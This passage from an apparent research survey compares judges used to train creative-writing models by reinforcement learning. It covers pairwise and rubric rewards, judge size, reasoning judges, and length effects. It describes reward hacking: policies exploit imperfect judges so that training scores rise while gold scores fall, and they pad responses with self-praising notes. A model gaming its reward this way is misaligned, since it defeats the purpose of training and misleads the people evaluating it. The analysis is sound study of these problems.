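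### What the Writing-RL controls show

In one of several controls, Lei and colleagues continued supervised training of their 7-billion-parameter model on good reference texts for the same tasks. This raised its WritingBench score only from 83.71 to 84.23, compared with 87.23 after reinforcement learning.

They also compared two rewards from a language model judge. Grading each draft on its own raised the score to 84.50, while pairwise comparison raised it to 86.98. The pairwise judge had the added advantage of seeing a reference text by Qwen-Plus, but the score still reached 86.80 when the references came from the policy's own starting model. The gain over individual grading therefore didn't depend on showing the judge a stronger model's text. The best available references left the score at 82.51, below its starting point, so references can also be too strong. When the policy could sometimes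 beat the references, the advantage of pairwise comparison most likely came from the comparison itself. This is the best evidence from these training runs that comparing drafts works better than grading them individually.

This experiment has two weaknesses. Lei and colleagues calculated their error ranges by repeating the evaluation three times, so the ranges don't show how much the result would vary if the training were repeated. They also scored the experiment only on WritingBench, whose critic had supplied the grades for selecting the training tasks. The model may therefore have shifted towards writing that this critic in particular scores highly.

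Creative-Writing-Bench is a more independent test of the full system, and all three models improved on it too. The 7-billion-parameter model, the weakest of the three, beats GPT-4o on WritingBench, 87.23 to 83.42, but loses to it on Creative-Writing-Bench, 73.19 to 80.45. The other two models beat GPT-4o on both.

Lei and colleagues replaced Qwen-Plus with DeepSeek-V3 as the training judge to check that the gains didn't depend on one judge. The average score over three benchmarks was 84.30, compared with 84.49 for Qwen-Plus. This makes it less likely that the policy had only learned preferences specific to Qwen-Plus, although the two judges may share some preferences.

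After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about very long documents rose from 27.6% to 31.8%. Scoring these questions requires no judge of writing. The training evidently didn't damage the model's ability to read, but the questions don't test whether it can tell a story.

### Scalar and mixed rewards

Papers on systems trained without a pairwise judge also report better writing, so a higher score alone isn't evidence for pairwise judging. RLMR combines a scalar score for quality with checks on whether a draft meets the prompt's constraints. LongWriter-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model, was trained with separate rewards for length, quality and formatting. It scored 82.92 on WritingBench in Lei and colleagues' tests, almost level with GPT-4o.

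LongWriter-Zero scored far lower with a newer judge. In *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro graded responses to the English literature tasks in WritingBench. LongWriter-Zero averaged 4.6 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for Qwen3.5-27B, a newer open model of similar size. On the paper's own story prompts, LongWriter-Zero wrote 2.2 times as many words as requested and repeated itself heavily.

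In Wei and colleagues' tests, WritingBench's critic gave LongWriter-Zero 76 out of 100 for literature and art. The two evaluations may differ in tasks and settings as well as judges, so the contrast isn't exact. Still, the contrast and the 8.87 score for a model with unreadable output suggest that the critic is too lenient with text that has broken down.

### A rubric and a human story

POLARIS, the method that Rajendhran and colleagues introduce, is probably the strongest rival to pairwise rewards. Its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reads one draft at a time and marks it against a detailed rubric. Six strengths, such as character depth and pacing, can earn up to 100 points in total. Ten faults, such as stock phrases, contradictions and over-explaining, can cost up to 151. The judge can also add or subtract up to 8 points for anything the rubric misses. The score is

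$$s = P - N + B - D$$

where *P* is the total for strengths, *N* the total for faults, *B* the bonus and *D* the extra penalty. Training divides this score by its maximum, 108, and adjusts it for repetition, near-empty output and length. GRPO then turns the results into advantages.

The rubric describes what different marks mean, which partly addresses the complaint that an 8 out of 10 is ambiguous. When Rajendhran and colleagues had three judges score the same stories, agreement was 0.64 with a bare list of criteria and 0.81 with an earlier version of their rubric, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The two sets of criteria also differed in content, so the descriptions may not explain all of the difference.

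POLARIS also adds a human story to each group. The team bought 100 anthologies, selected 1,388 stories of up to 4,000 words, and had Gemini 3 Flash write a prompt to fit each one. For each prompt, the policy writes five drafts and the published story joins them as the sixth member. Its advantage is

$$A^{*} = \alpha\,\frac{r^{*} - m}{s_d}$$

where *r*\* is the story's reward, and *m* and *s*_d are the mean and standard deviation of the five drafts' rewards. The weight α rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 training steps and then stays there.

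Suppose the drafts get rewards of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, and the human story gets 0.65. Once α reaches 0.4, the best draft and the human story both have an advantage of 1.58, so training pushes the policy equally hard towards each. If the drafts' rewards were half as far from their mean, the best draft's advantage would still be 1.58, but the human story's would be 3.16. The human story therefore has the most influence when the drafts get similar rewards and GRPO has little else to learn from. In the usual training loop, by contrast, the policy never sees a better text to imitate.

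Rajendhran and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3.5-9B and compared it with two controls. One used the rubric without human stories, and the other used only supervised training to imitate the human stories. GPT-5.4 scored Story Quality, the team's rubric, and EQ-Bench Creative. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored WritingBench.

| Version of the 9B model | Story Quality | EQ-Bench Creative | WritingBench, literature |
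|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.5 | 59.2 | 6.8 |
| Imitation only | −60.6 | 26.7 | 2.7 |
| Rubric reward only | 49.7 | 69.7 | 7.8 |
| Rubric reward and human stories | 52.1 | 70.3 | 7.9 |

The rubric reward accounts for 31.2 of the 33.6 points gained on Story Quality. Human stories added the other 2.4 points, and 6.4 points on requests for 8,000 to 12,000 words. Each version had only one training run, so the 2.4-point difference in particular could be due to chance. Training by imitation alone on the same stories severely damaged the model.

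These results weaken the claim that scores for single texts are too coarse to train on. In Lei and colleagues' experiment, training on such scores added less than one point on WritingBench. POLARIS used a more detailed rubric and a newer judge, either of which might explain its larger gains. Neither team compared the two approaches directly by training otherwise identical models, one with a POLARIS-style rubric and the other with a pairwise judge.

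Noise may still be a problem for single marks. When GPT-5.4 scored the same stories three times with the earlier rubric, the marks for a story had a standard deviation of about 8 points. Rajendhran and colleagues report that this noise explained only 2.6% of the variation in scores, which counts as excellent reliability on the measure they use. But the stories in their sample ranged from broken text to the best work of leading models. Five drafts by one policy differ much less in quality, so an error of 8 points could easily change their order.

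The model trained by imitation also exposed a flaw in the scoring formula of EQ-Bench Longform, a related benchmark with 12 criteria. The judge marked the broken model's plot, characters and coherence very low, but the standard formula gives forced poetry and metaphor five times the weight of any other criterion. The broken model used hardly any metaphors, so it got nearly full marks for avoiding forced ones, and these marks made up about two-thirds of its total. It scored 41.9, above the untrained model's 32.2 and close to POLARIS's 45.7. When Rajendhran and colleagues weighted the criteria equally, the broken model fell to 26.0, while the untrained model rose to 42.6 and POLARIS to 59.8.

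### Elo from the judge that supplied the reward

In an Elo ranking on 45 of the POLARIS team's own test prompts, training raised the 9-billion-parameter model from 1086 to 1419, just below the human stories at 1464. On the usual chess scale, the trained model should win 87% of its comparisons with the untrained one and 44% of those with human stories. Each comparison covers one aspect of two stories, such as plot or dialogue, so these percentages don't measure how often whole stories were preferred.

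Gemini 3 Flash judged these comparisons and had also supplied the training reward. Rajendhran and colleagues chose it because Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict in both orders for only 31% of fairly close pairs, which made it unusable for pairwise judging. Still, POLARIS had been trained throughout on Gemini 3 Flash's judgments. The table shows the Elo ratings beside GPT-5.4's Story Quality scores on all 180 prompts.

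| Writer | Elo from Gemini 3 Flash | Story Quality from GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1574 | 72.4 |
| Human authors | 1464 | 68.7 |
| POLARIS, 9B | 1419 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1387 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1335 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1285 | 42.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1283 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 1086 | 18.5 |

With GPT-5.4 as the judge, POLARIS still improves greatly on its starting model. But it drops below Gemini 3.1 Pro, its clear lead over Gemma 4 31B almost disappears, and it is no longer close to the human authors. Even this isn't a fully independent check, because GPT-5.4 was applying the rubric used in training. (GPT-5.4 also ranks its own stories first, but so does Gemini 3 Flash.)

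Rajendhran and colleagues argue that the Elo results can't come from a judge favouring its own stories, since Gemini 3 Flash ranks its stories below those of POLARIS. That rules out self-preference, but the more relevant bias is a policy overfitting to the judge's preferences. Gemini 3 Flash would be expected to rank such a policy's stories above its own, because only the policy was trained with Gemini 3 Flash's judgments as the reward.

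Claude Sonnet 5, made by a third company, provided a better check. Rajendhran and colleagues used it to repeat an Elo comparison on EQ-Bench Creative with five of the models, changing only the judge. The expected win rate of POLARIS against its untrained version fell from 86% under Gemini 3 Flash to 80% under Sonnet 5. Against the better of two larger open models, it fell from 70% to 61%. On LongBench-Write, the gain in quality over the untrained model was 15.1 points under Gemini 3.1 Pro and 14.8 under Sonnet 5. The improvement over the starting model therefore holds up well under other judges, but the near-tie with human authors depends on the training judge.

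### A test for any reported gain

A machine-scored gain is easier to interpret if the scoring judge was independent of the training judge, the comparison controlled for length, and only one thing changed between runs. A scorer with a different model name still isn't independent if it chose the training data or learned from the same preferences. A judge may reward extra words, so the lengths should at least appear beside the scores. If more than one thing changed, the gain may come from a new algorithm, an extra penalty or better data.

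| Comparison | Independent scorer? | Length controlled? | One change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing-Zero and scalar reward, in-house test | Doubtful: company preferences in both | No, though Writing-Zero wrote less | No: judge and algorithm |
| UniCreative before and after, WritingBench | Yes | Only through a training penalty | No: verdicts and two penalties |
| Writing-RL, pairwise and single marks | Partly: scorer helped choose the data | Training judge told to ignore it | Nearly: a reference text came with the comparison |
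| POLARIS before and after, Elo | No: same judge | Partly: one of 12 aspects compared | No: rubric, penalties and human stories |
| POLARIS with and without human stories, Story Quality | Yes, but with the training rubric | Similar lengths, reported separately | Nearly: five drafts per group instead of six |

The last comparison comes closest to passing, but its gain is small, at 2.4 points. It tests the value of human stories, so it doesn't show whether training with a pairwise judge produces a better writing model than training with a judge that scores one draft at a time.

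## Experiments on which judges train the best writers

To find out which kind of judge trains better writers, a team would have to train many policies the same way and change only the judge. Raychev and colleagues came close in 16 main training runs, all on short stories. Their judges were more accurate when they reasoned before deciding, but policies trained with judges that gave only a verdict were usually rated higher.

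### How the experiment works

The experiment uses three layers of models, all from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family. The top layer is the gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model that stands in for readers. The team trained it to pick the story with more Reddit votes, using 21,000 pairs of stories from LitBench and showing it each pair in both orders. On 1,000 other pairs, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. It gives a verdict without reasons.

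The gold judge then labelled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, and the team used these labels to train smaller judges in five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with two versions of each size. The verdict-only judge was trained with supervised learning and outputs just A or B. The reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict and was trained with GRPO, which rewarded it for matching the gold judge's verdict. Both versions receive the same short prompt, which asks which reply better fulfils the instruction and lists no criteria for good fiction. Any such criteria must therefore come from the labels or from the original Qwen3 model.

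The team then used the smaller judges to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters by online DPO, with the judge picking the better of two drafts for each prompt. The main runs used 90,000 prompts. Every 10 training steps, the policy wrote stories for a fixed set of test prompts. The gold judge compared the stories from these snapshots of the policy, and the team fitted Elo ratings to the results. Most runs had 47 snapshots over about 460 steps.

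In this experiment, a policy counts as better if the gold judge rates it higher; no human readers took part. A judge's static accuracy is how often it agrees with the gold judge on pairs of human-written stories. If a smaller judge matches the gold judge 83% of the time, and the two judges' errors are independent, it would match the Reddit votes only about 69% of the time.

### Why ratings rise and then fall

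Gao and colleagues had already found a simple formula for what happens when a policy trains for a long time against an imperfect judge. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, so that *d* measures how far training has moved the policy. In their reinforcement learning runs, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted for each reward model. Moving away from the starting model pays at first, but the logarithm keeps growing, and eventually further movement lowers the score. Setting the derivative to zero gives the position and height of the peak:

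$$d^{*} = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R(d^{*}) = b\,d^{*}$$

In an invented example with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, the score peaks at 1.8 when *d* is about 4.5, and the whole gain is gone when *d* reaches 12.2. If *b* is 0.3, the score peaks at 3.1 when *d* is 10.3. Gao and colleagues tested reward models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters and could fit them all with the same *a*, changing only *b*. The bigger models gave higher peaks, so in their setup a better reward model mostly postponed the decline.

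DPO has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between distance and win rate, but it didn't stop the win rate from declining and may have made the decline worse.

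One of Raychev and colleagues' runs shows the pattern clearly. They trained a policy with 4 billion parameters under a reasoning judge of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from that judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating from the gold judge fell from 803 to 501. The two scales aren't comparable, but the changes imply that the training judge would prefer the later stories to the earlier ones about 72% of the time, and the gold judge only about 15% of the time.

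### The more accurate judges trained weaker writers

Reasoning judges had higher static accuracy than verdict-only judges at all five sizes. Fein and colleagues' judges, by contrast, became less accurate when they reasoned. The difference may come from how the judges learned to reason, since Fein and colleagues trained theirs on another model's explanations. When Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge in a similar way, its accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 64.7%. GRPO, which let the judge develop its own reasoning to reach the right verdict, raised it to 83.2%.

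The ranking reversed when the judges were used to train policies. The table shows how much higher the verdict-only run's rating peaked than the reasoning run's, and how often the gold judge should prefer the verdict-only policy's stories if the Elo formula holds.

| Policy | Judge | Peak gap in Elo | 95% interval | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
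| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

Verdict-only judges trained the better writer in seven of the eight settings. Their average lead over all eight was 126 Elo, which corresponds to a win rate of about 67%, and five of the intervals lie wholly above zero. In the eighth setting, which used the smallest policy, the reasoning judge had a small lead that could easily be due to chance.

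Comparing peaks is risky because each peak is the highest of 47 noisy ratings. In one run, the rating jumped from 414 to 542 between two neighbouring snapshots. The team also averaged each run's five best snapshots, and verdict-only judges again won in seven of eight settings, by an average of 107 Elo.

Policies trained with verdict-only judges also kept more of their gains, losing an average of 60 Elo from peak to final snapshot, compared with 130 for those trained with reasoning judges. Noise accounts for part of both losses, since any run whose ratings fluctuate will end below its peak, but the difference fits the rise and fall in the example above.

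The team found a similar reversal among checkpoints of a single reasoning judge, saved every 50 steps. They used each checkpoint to train a policy on 40,000 prompts. The judge's static accuracy rose throughout, from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% at step 250 and 82.3% at step 300. Yet the step-250 judge produced a better policy than the step-300 judge. The paper doesn't report the rating gap between these two policies, and the team trained only one policy per checkpoint. The result therefore suggests that higher static accuracy doesn't always produce a better policy, but it doesn't establish when to stop training a judge.

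A possible reason is that the judge's reasoning got worse as its verdicts got better. GRPO rewarded only the verdict, so a judge could learn reasoning that leads to the right answer on human-written stories but fails on a policy's drafts. Raychev and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, but *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and two Chinese universities, provides some support. In its experiments, a judge's reasons came to match those people give less closely when training rewarded only correct verdicts. Rewarding sound reasons as well reversed the decline. Policies trained with the improved judge gained 7% on the creative writing part of Arena Hard v2, a benchmark scored by another model.

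### Bigger judges and bigger policies

Larger judges trained better writers, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, verdict-only judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters gave peak ratings of 1488, 1549 and 1719. At these ratings, the gold judge should prefer the policy trained by the largest judge to the one trained by the smallest about 79% of the time. A model that judges its own drafts, as Kimi K2 does, can't get this gain because its judge can't be larger than its writer.

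Increasing the size of reasoning judges helped less consistently. The 8-billion-parameter judge trained a policy that peaked at 1507, slightly higher than the one trained by a verdict-only judge half its size, but the policy trained by the 14-billion-parameter judge peaked at 1451.

Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula to all 16 runs, using the average of each run's five best ratings. For verdict-only judges, doubling the judge's size is associated with a gain of 136 Elo, and doubling the policy's size with a gain of 176. For reasoning judges, the gains are 116 and 119, respectively. These are rough averages because the formula has six coefficients fitted to only 16 runs. They also overstate the gain from very large judges. Increasing the size of a verdict-only judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters with the same policy raised the average rating from 1467 to 1630, or about 90 Elo per doubling.

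The better way to divide a fixed number of parameters between writer and judge depended on whether the judge wrote out its reasoning. With verdict-only judging, an 8-billion-parameter writer and a 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 1645, while swapping the two sizes gave 1513. With reasoning, the larger judge did better, averaging 1488 against 1402 for the smaller one. The comparison doesn't account for running compute, and a judge that writes out its reasoning uses far more per verdict than one that outputs a letter.

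Larger policies also began to decline sooner under a reasoning judge. With the judge fixed at 4 billion parameters, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. A more capable policy may find the judge's weaknesses faster. Gao and colleagues did not see this effect when they compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, whose gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. But they measured KL divergence rather than training steps, so both results could be true if larger policies reach the same divergence in fewer steps.

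### Loosening the limit on the policy

Raychev and colleagues tried five values of β in DPO with a verdict-only judge, and the smallest did best, even though a small β lets the policy move further from its starting model, which should make reward hacking easier. The gold rating peaked at about 378 with β at 0.1 and reached 1122 with β at 0.002. Ratings did not rise steadily as β fell, since 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01.

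The training judge's and the gold judge's ratings both rose, so the gains on one didn't come at the expense of the other. But these runs stopped at step 260, and a smaller β also lets the policy move away from its starting point faster. By the study's KL figures, which the team had smoothed and could not fully reconstruct, the policy with the smallest β had a KL divergence about 15 times that of the policy with the largest. All five policies may still have been on the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curve, with the smallest-β policy furthest along. A longer run could show whether that policy's gold ratings would also have been the first to fall. The result is a good reason not to set β at 0.1 for a short run, but it doesn't show that the KL limit is unnecessary.

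### Whether reasoning is to blame

The main comparison varies both whether the judges reason and how they were trained. The verdict-only judges were trained with supervised learning and the reasoning judges with GRPO, so the training method could have caused the weaker policies. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their result as a comparison of two complete recipes.

Another of their experiments suggests that reasoning does not by itself make a judge worse at training writers. They used Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters to judge stories for policies of the same size. When the judges were untrained, the reasoning judge's policy peaked at 542 and the verdict-only judge's at 476. Training the judges reversed the order, with peaks of 803 for the reasoning judge's policy and 961 for the verdict-only judge's.

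At step 460, the policy under the trained reasoning judge had fallen to 501, slightly below the 542 of the policy under the untrained one, though it had been ahead 10 steps earlier. GRPO had raised the accuracy of a judge of this kind from about 60% to over 80%, but this had brought the policy little benefit by the end of the run.

The experiments lack an obvious comparison with a verdict-only judge trained with GRPO. If policies trained against that judge declined as the reasoning judge's did, that would suggest GRPO, rather than reasoning, caused the decline. Repeating the existing runs would also help, because each setting had only one training run per judge. The intervals in the table come from resampling the gold judge's comparisons, so they don't measure how much the gap would vary between training runs.

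### A gold judge of the same kind

A more serious problem is that the gold judge is itself a verdict-only Qwen3 model trained with supervised learning, so the smaller verdict-only judges are miniature versions of it. All of these judges were trained on human-written stories, and the policies' drafts grow less like those stories as training continues. On unfamiliar text, the judges might revert to the preferences the original Qwen3 shows when it answers without reasoning. The gold judge would then favor policies for matching preferences it shares with the smaller verdict-only judges, whether or not readers share them. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility and propose comparing the gold judge's verdicts on early and late drafts with those of the Qwen3 model it was trained from. The gold judge also gave high ratings to a policy whose stories nearly all began with the same line, which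 is another reason to doubt its judgment.

The team tried a different judge, the much larger Qwen3-235B, in two settings with a 4-billion-parameter policy. In each setting, the new judge compared stories from the snapshots with the highest gold ratings on 40 prompts. It chose the verdict-only policy's story 17 times out of 40 when the training judges had 4 billion parameters, and 25 times when they had 14 billion. Across both settings, the verdict-only policy won 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with an interval from 41.7% to 63.1%.

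The team calls this inconclusive, which is fair as to which policy is better. It is less kind to the size of the advantage. The gold ratings imply win rates of about 69% and 82% in these two settings, or about 60 wins in 80. The new judge's results fall well short of that, and the upper ends of its intervals, 57.8% and 75.8%, are below the predicted rates in both settings. Some shortfall was likely, because the team chose the snapshots for their high gold ratings and good luck would have helped to put them there. Still, much of the verdict-only advantage seems to depend on who is judging. (The new judge also gave only verdicts, belonged to the same family and saw each pair in just one order, so it is hardly the last word.)

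*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) is the closest to a replication, but its results point the other way. It also reports training policies with reasoning and non-reasoning Qwen3 judges, using 1.7-billion-parameter judges on tasks without checkable answers. All the policies eventually earned very high rewards from their own judges. Those trained with non-reasoning judges got there faster, but their quality as scored by the gold judge fell to a very low level. Policies trained with reasoning judges reached a higher peak under the gold judge and declined less. With judges of the same size and a 4-billion-parameter policy, Raychev and colleagues had found a 145 Elo lead for the policy trained with the verdict-only judge.

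The gold judge in that experiment was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. In both studies, the winning judges worked in the same way as the gold judge. This could be coincidence, since the tasks and training recipes also differed, but it is what one would expect if a gold judge favours policies trained by judges that work the way it does. Scoring both sets of policies with both gold judges would be an easy way to check, though having people judge the policies' writing would be better.

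### How well accuracy predicts training results

Earlier work on scalar reward models showed that accuracy on a fixed test set only partly predicts how well a reward model trains a policy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models of varying quality by reversing different shares of the training labels. They used each model in turn as the gold standard and treated the others as imperfect copies of it. For each copy, they measured how much of the possible improvement in gold score a policy achieved when optimized against that copy. The correlation between this share and the copy's accuracy was 0.75 when the copy was used to pick the best of several answers, and 0.64 when it was used to train a policy with PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality.

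Accuracy was a better predictor in the one study of this kind that asked people to judge the results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used nine reward models to train copies of the same Llama model with DPO, then collected 12,190 blind votes on the copies' answers from users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. Accuracy on recorded human preferences predicted the votes best, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on RewardBench, the standard test at the time, correlated negatively with the votes, so the choice of test pairs mattered. The choice of measure also mattered, since even on the same recorded preferences, how well a reward model ranked 20 chatbots overall had almost no correlation with the votes.

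Among these nine, larger judges did not consistently train better writers. The model trained with a 340-billion-parameter reward model came last, just below the untrained Llama, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model did better than the 20-billion-parameter one from the same family. The benefit of a larger judge in Raychev and colleagues' runs probably depends on the judges having the same training data.

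The RLCS comparison of generative and scalar judges held the training algorithm fixed, unlike the Writing-Zero comparison. Li and colleagues trained one 72-billion-parameter writer with their generative judge and another with the scalar model. People preferred stories from the writer trained with the generative judge, with a win rate of 62.7%. But the generative judge was also about 14 points more accurate on the screenwriters' pairs, and accuracy alone might explain the result. It therefore doesn't follow that the generative judge's benefit "extends beyond mere preference prediction accuracy", as Li and colleagues conclude. Showing a separate benefit from written reasons would require two equally accurate judges.

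These findings are consistent if static accuracy is good for ruling out bad judges but poor for ranking good ones. In RLCS, a 14-point gap in accuracy was associated with better stories, and in Raychev and colleagues' runs, training a judge from 60% to over 80% accuracy raised the policy's peak. But a three-point gap between two versions of the same judge did not help them choose between the two.

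A better test might narrow that gap. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for one using 14 reward models for mathematics, where a right answer leaves no doubt about the label. They measured how badly each model misleads a policy by comparing the curve of its own scores, *g*, with the curve of true quality, *f*, as optimization increases up to a limit *k*:

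$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

A γ of zero means that the reward model's scores follow true quality all the way. Reward models with a low γ trained better policies, but measuring γ for a single model took more than 500,000 runs of that model, so the team looked for a test that could predict γ with fewer runs.

Scores on RewardBench, which compares a human solution with a faulty GPT-4 solution, explained at most about 3% of the differences in γ. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could score well by relying on style or length. When the test instead compared one correct machine-written solution with nine wrong ones from various models, scores explained 80% to 94% of the differences. Wen and colleagues likewise found that accuracy was a better predictor when there were more responses per prompt.

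If this carries over to fiction, LitBench's pairs of human-written stories are a poor way to choose a judge for training. A more useful test would have the judge compare many drafts for each prompt, written by several models, including policies late in training, and check its choices against labels from human readers.

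## Length, padding and purple prose in trained models

A change in rating doesn't show how the writing changed. Some changes are easy to measure, such as the length of a text and how much of it explains why it is good. Purple prose is harder to measure, and the evidence on it is more limited.

### Self-explanation in Writing-Zero

Jia and colleagues measured the length of three models' responses on an internal creative writing test. They also measured the length of the explanation, the part of each response that justified or praised the rest. The last two columns below are calculated from their averages, assuming that the response length includes the explanation.

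| Model | Response length | Self-explanation | Share of response | Remaining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, scalar reward with GRPO | 1,872 | 417 | 22% | 1,455 |
| Writing-Zero (pairwise judge with BRPO) | 1,292 | 58 | 4% | 1,234 |
| Supervised model | 1,251 | 125 | 10% | 1,126 |

The paper gives no unit. Most of the data was Chinese, so the figures could be characters or tokens, but the proportions are the same either way.

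The first two models started from the same base model, but the one trained with the scalar reward wrote about seven times as much explanation of its own work. Its responses were 580 units longer, and explanations account for 359 of those. Without them, its texts would still be 18% longer. The supervised model had no reinforcement learning for writing and still produced more explanation than Writing-Zero, so a model can also learn to add explanations from its training examples.

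The counts show that Writing-Zero padded less than its scalar counterpart, but not that this was because its judge compared drafts. The judge's prompt also told it to lower the mark for relevance when a response "includes some unnecessary information", and a scalar model has no prompt in which to put such a rule. A judge that read one draft at a time under the same rule might have discouraged padding just as well. The two runs also used different algorithms. A pairwise judge can still favour the longer of two drafts.

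GRPO itself can affect length. In the version that Jia and colleagues print, the algorithm divides each draft's contribution by the draft's length. If a losing draft of 1,000 tokens has an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.001. In a draft twice as long with the same advantage, each token gets half that weight. Padding therefore reduces the penalty per token for a bad draft, whatever the judge prefers. Good drafts, by contrast, get more reinforcement per token when they are short. The paper doesn't specify whether BRPO keeps this division.

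The scalar-trained model in the table is also the one whose output became largely unreadable. Jia and colleagues don't report when in training they measured the length of its output, so some of the 1,872 units may be gibberish.

Comparing the two models that started from the supervised model would be cleaner, since neither reportedly collapsed. The paper has no counts for them, but it prints their responses to three requests. Asked for the text of a farewell card for a cat that had lived with its owner for 15 years, the scalar-trained model wrote four versions in different styles and added four notes on its design. Writing-R1, trained with the pairwise judge, wrote one poem and added five notes. For a photo caption alluding to the film *Roman Holiday*, the scalar-trained model offered five captions and analysed them, while Writing-R1 offered two and analysed the first in three points. The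 third request, for a message to a friend after a break-up, was the only one for which Writing-R1 added no commentary. The scalar-trained model followed its message with an analysis of why it showed emotional intelligence.

Writing-R1 appended unrequested notes in two of the three examples, even though the team probably chose those examples to show the difference between the models. Three examples are too few to establish a rate, but pairwise training seems to have shortened the model's responses without stopping it from adding such notes, as its starting model already did.

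### Long stories shrink and short pieces swell

Wei and colleagues found that during reinforcement learning, policies often wrote too little when the task called for a long narrative and too much when it called for a short piece. They give no figures for this, but a judge that simply rewarded long texts would not explain the pattern, because it would have lengthened both.

The judge's training data may be part of the explanation. Most of AC-GenRM's examples came from LitBench, whose test stories average about 550 words. If the judge favors texts of roughly that length, it could push models to write longer greeting cards and shorter novel chapters. Nobody has tested this, and the judge also trained on several thousand short greetings, which should have taught it to accept short texts.

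Some deployed models show a similar pattern. Rajendhran and colleagues asked each model for stories of various lengths and divided the number of words it wrote by the number requested, so a value of 1 means the length was exactly right.

| Model | 1,000–2,000 words requested | 4,000–6,000 | 8,000–12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.52 | 1.26 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.26 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
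| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.21 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 1.10 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 1.06 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| POLARIS, 9B | 1.09 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

Most of these models write too much for the shortest requests and too little for the longest, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the clear exception. The outputs alone don't show why. A reward could cause this pattern, but so could a shortage of long stories in the training data or the tests' response limits of roughly 14,000 to 33,000 tokens.

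The last two rows come closer to a before-and-after comparison. For requests of 6,000 to 8,000 words, the ratio fell from 0.98 to 0.83 after POLARIS training, even though the reward penalized short stories. But the training stories never exceeded 4,000 words, and the trained model was tested with a lower token limit than the untrained one.

Rajendhran and colleagues also explain how a judge can inadvertently encourage short stories. Their rubric subtracts points for faults, and a short story has fewer sentences in which the judge can find them. Suppose two stories each earn 70 points for their strengths and contain one 3-point mistake in every 500 words. A 1,000-word story would score 64 and a 4,000-word story 46, although both are written with equal care. Under the rubric, the judge should weigh the severity of faults above their number, which ought to reduce the problem, but the team still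 saw short drafts receive inflated scores.

A pairwise judge that checks for contradictions could also favor shorter stories, since each extra scene is another chance to make a mistake. But it might instead prefer the longer draft because it contains more good moments. Which tendency is stronger probably depends on the length of the texts and on what the judge detects first.

The same problem complicates the evaluation of finished models. On requests for 8,000 to 12,000 words, Gemma 4 31B scored 47.1 on Story Quality and POLARIS 44.1, but Gemma wrote only 36% of the words requested and POLARIS 72%. The judge scored the stories without being given the requested lengths. Rajendhran and colleagues therefore also report an adjusted score, which rescales Story Quality to 0 to 100 and multiplies it by the ratio of actual to requested length (or by the inverse, if the story is too long). Applying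 this rule to the averages gives Gemma about 28 and POLARIS about 55. POLARIS moves ahead because the rule halves the score of a story that is half the requested length. That is reasonable for someone who needs the full length, but a reader who mainly wants a good story might disagree.

### What length controls cost

The simplest remedy is to make length part of the reward. POLARIS does this twice, with a penalty for missing the target and with a factor that shrinks the reward for short drafts. Leaving out its cut-offs for extreme cases, the reward is

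$$r = (q - p)\,\max\left(0.15,\ \sqrt{n/n_t}\right)$$

where *q* is the Story Quality score divided by its maximum of 108, *p* is the total of the penalties, *n* is the number of words in the draft and *n*_t is the target.

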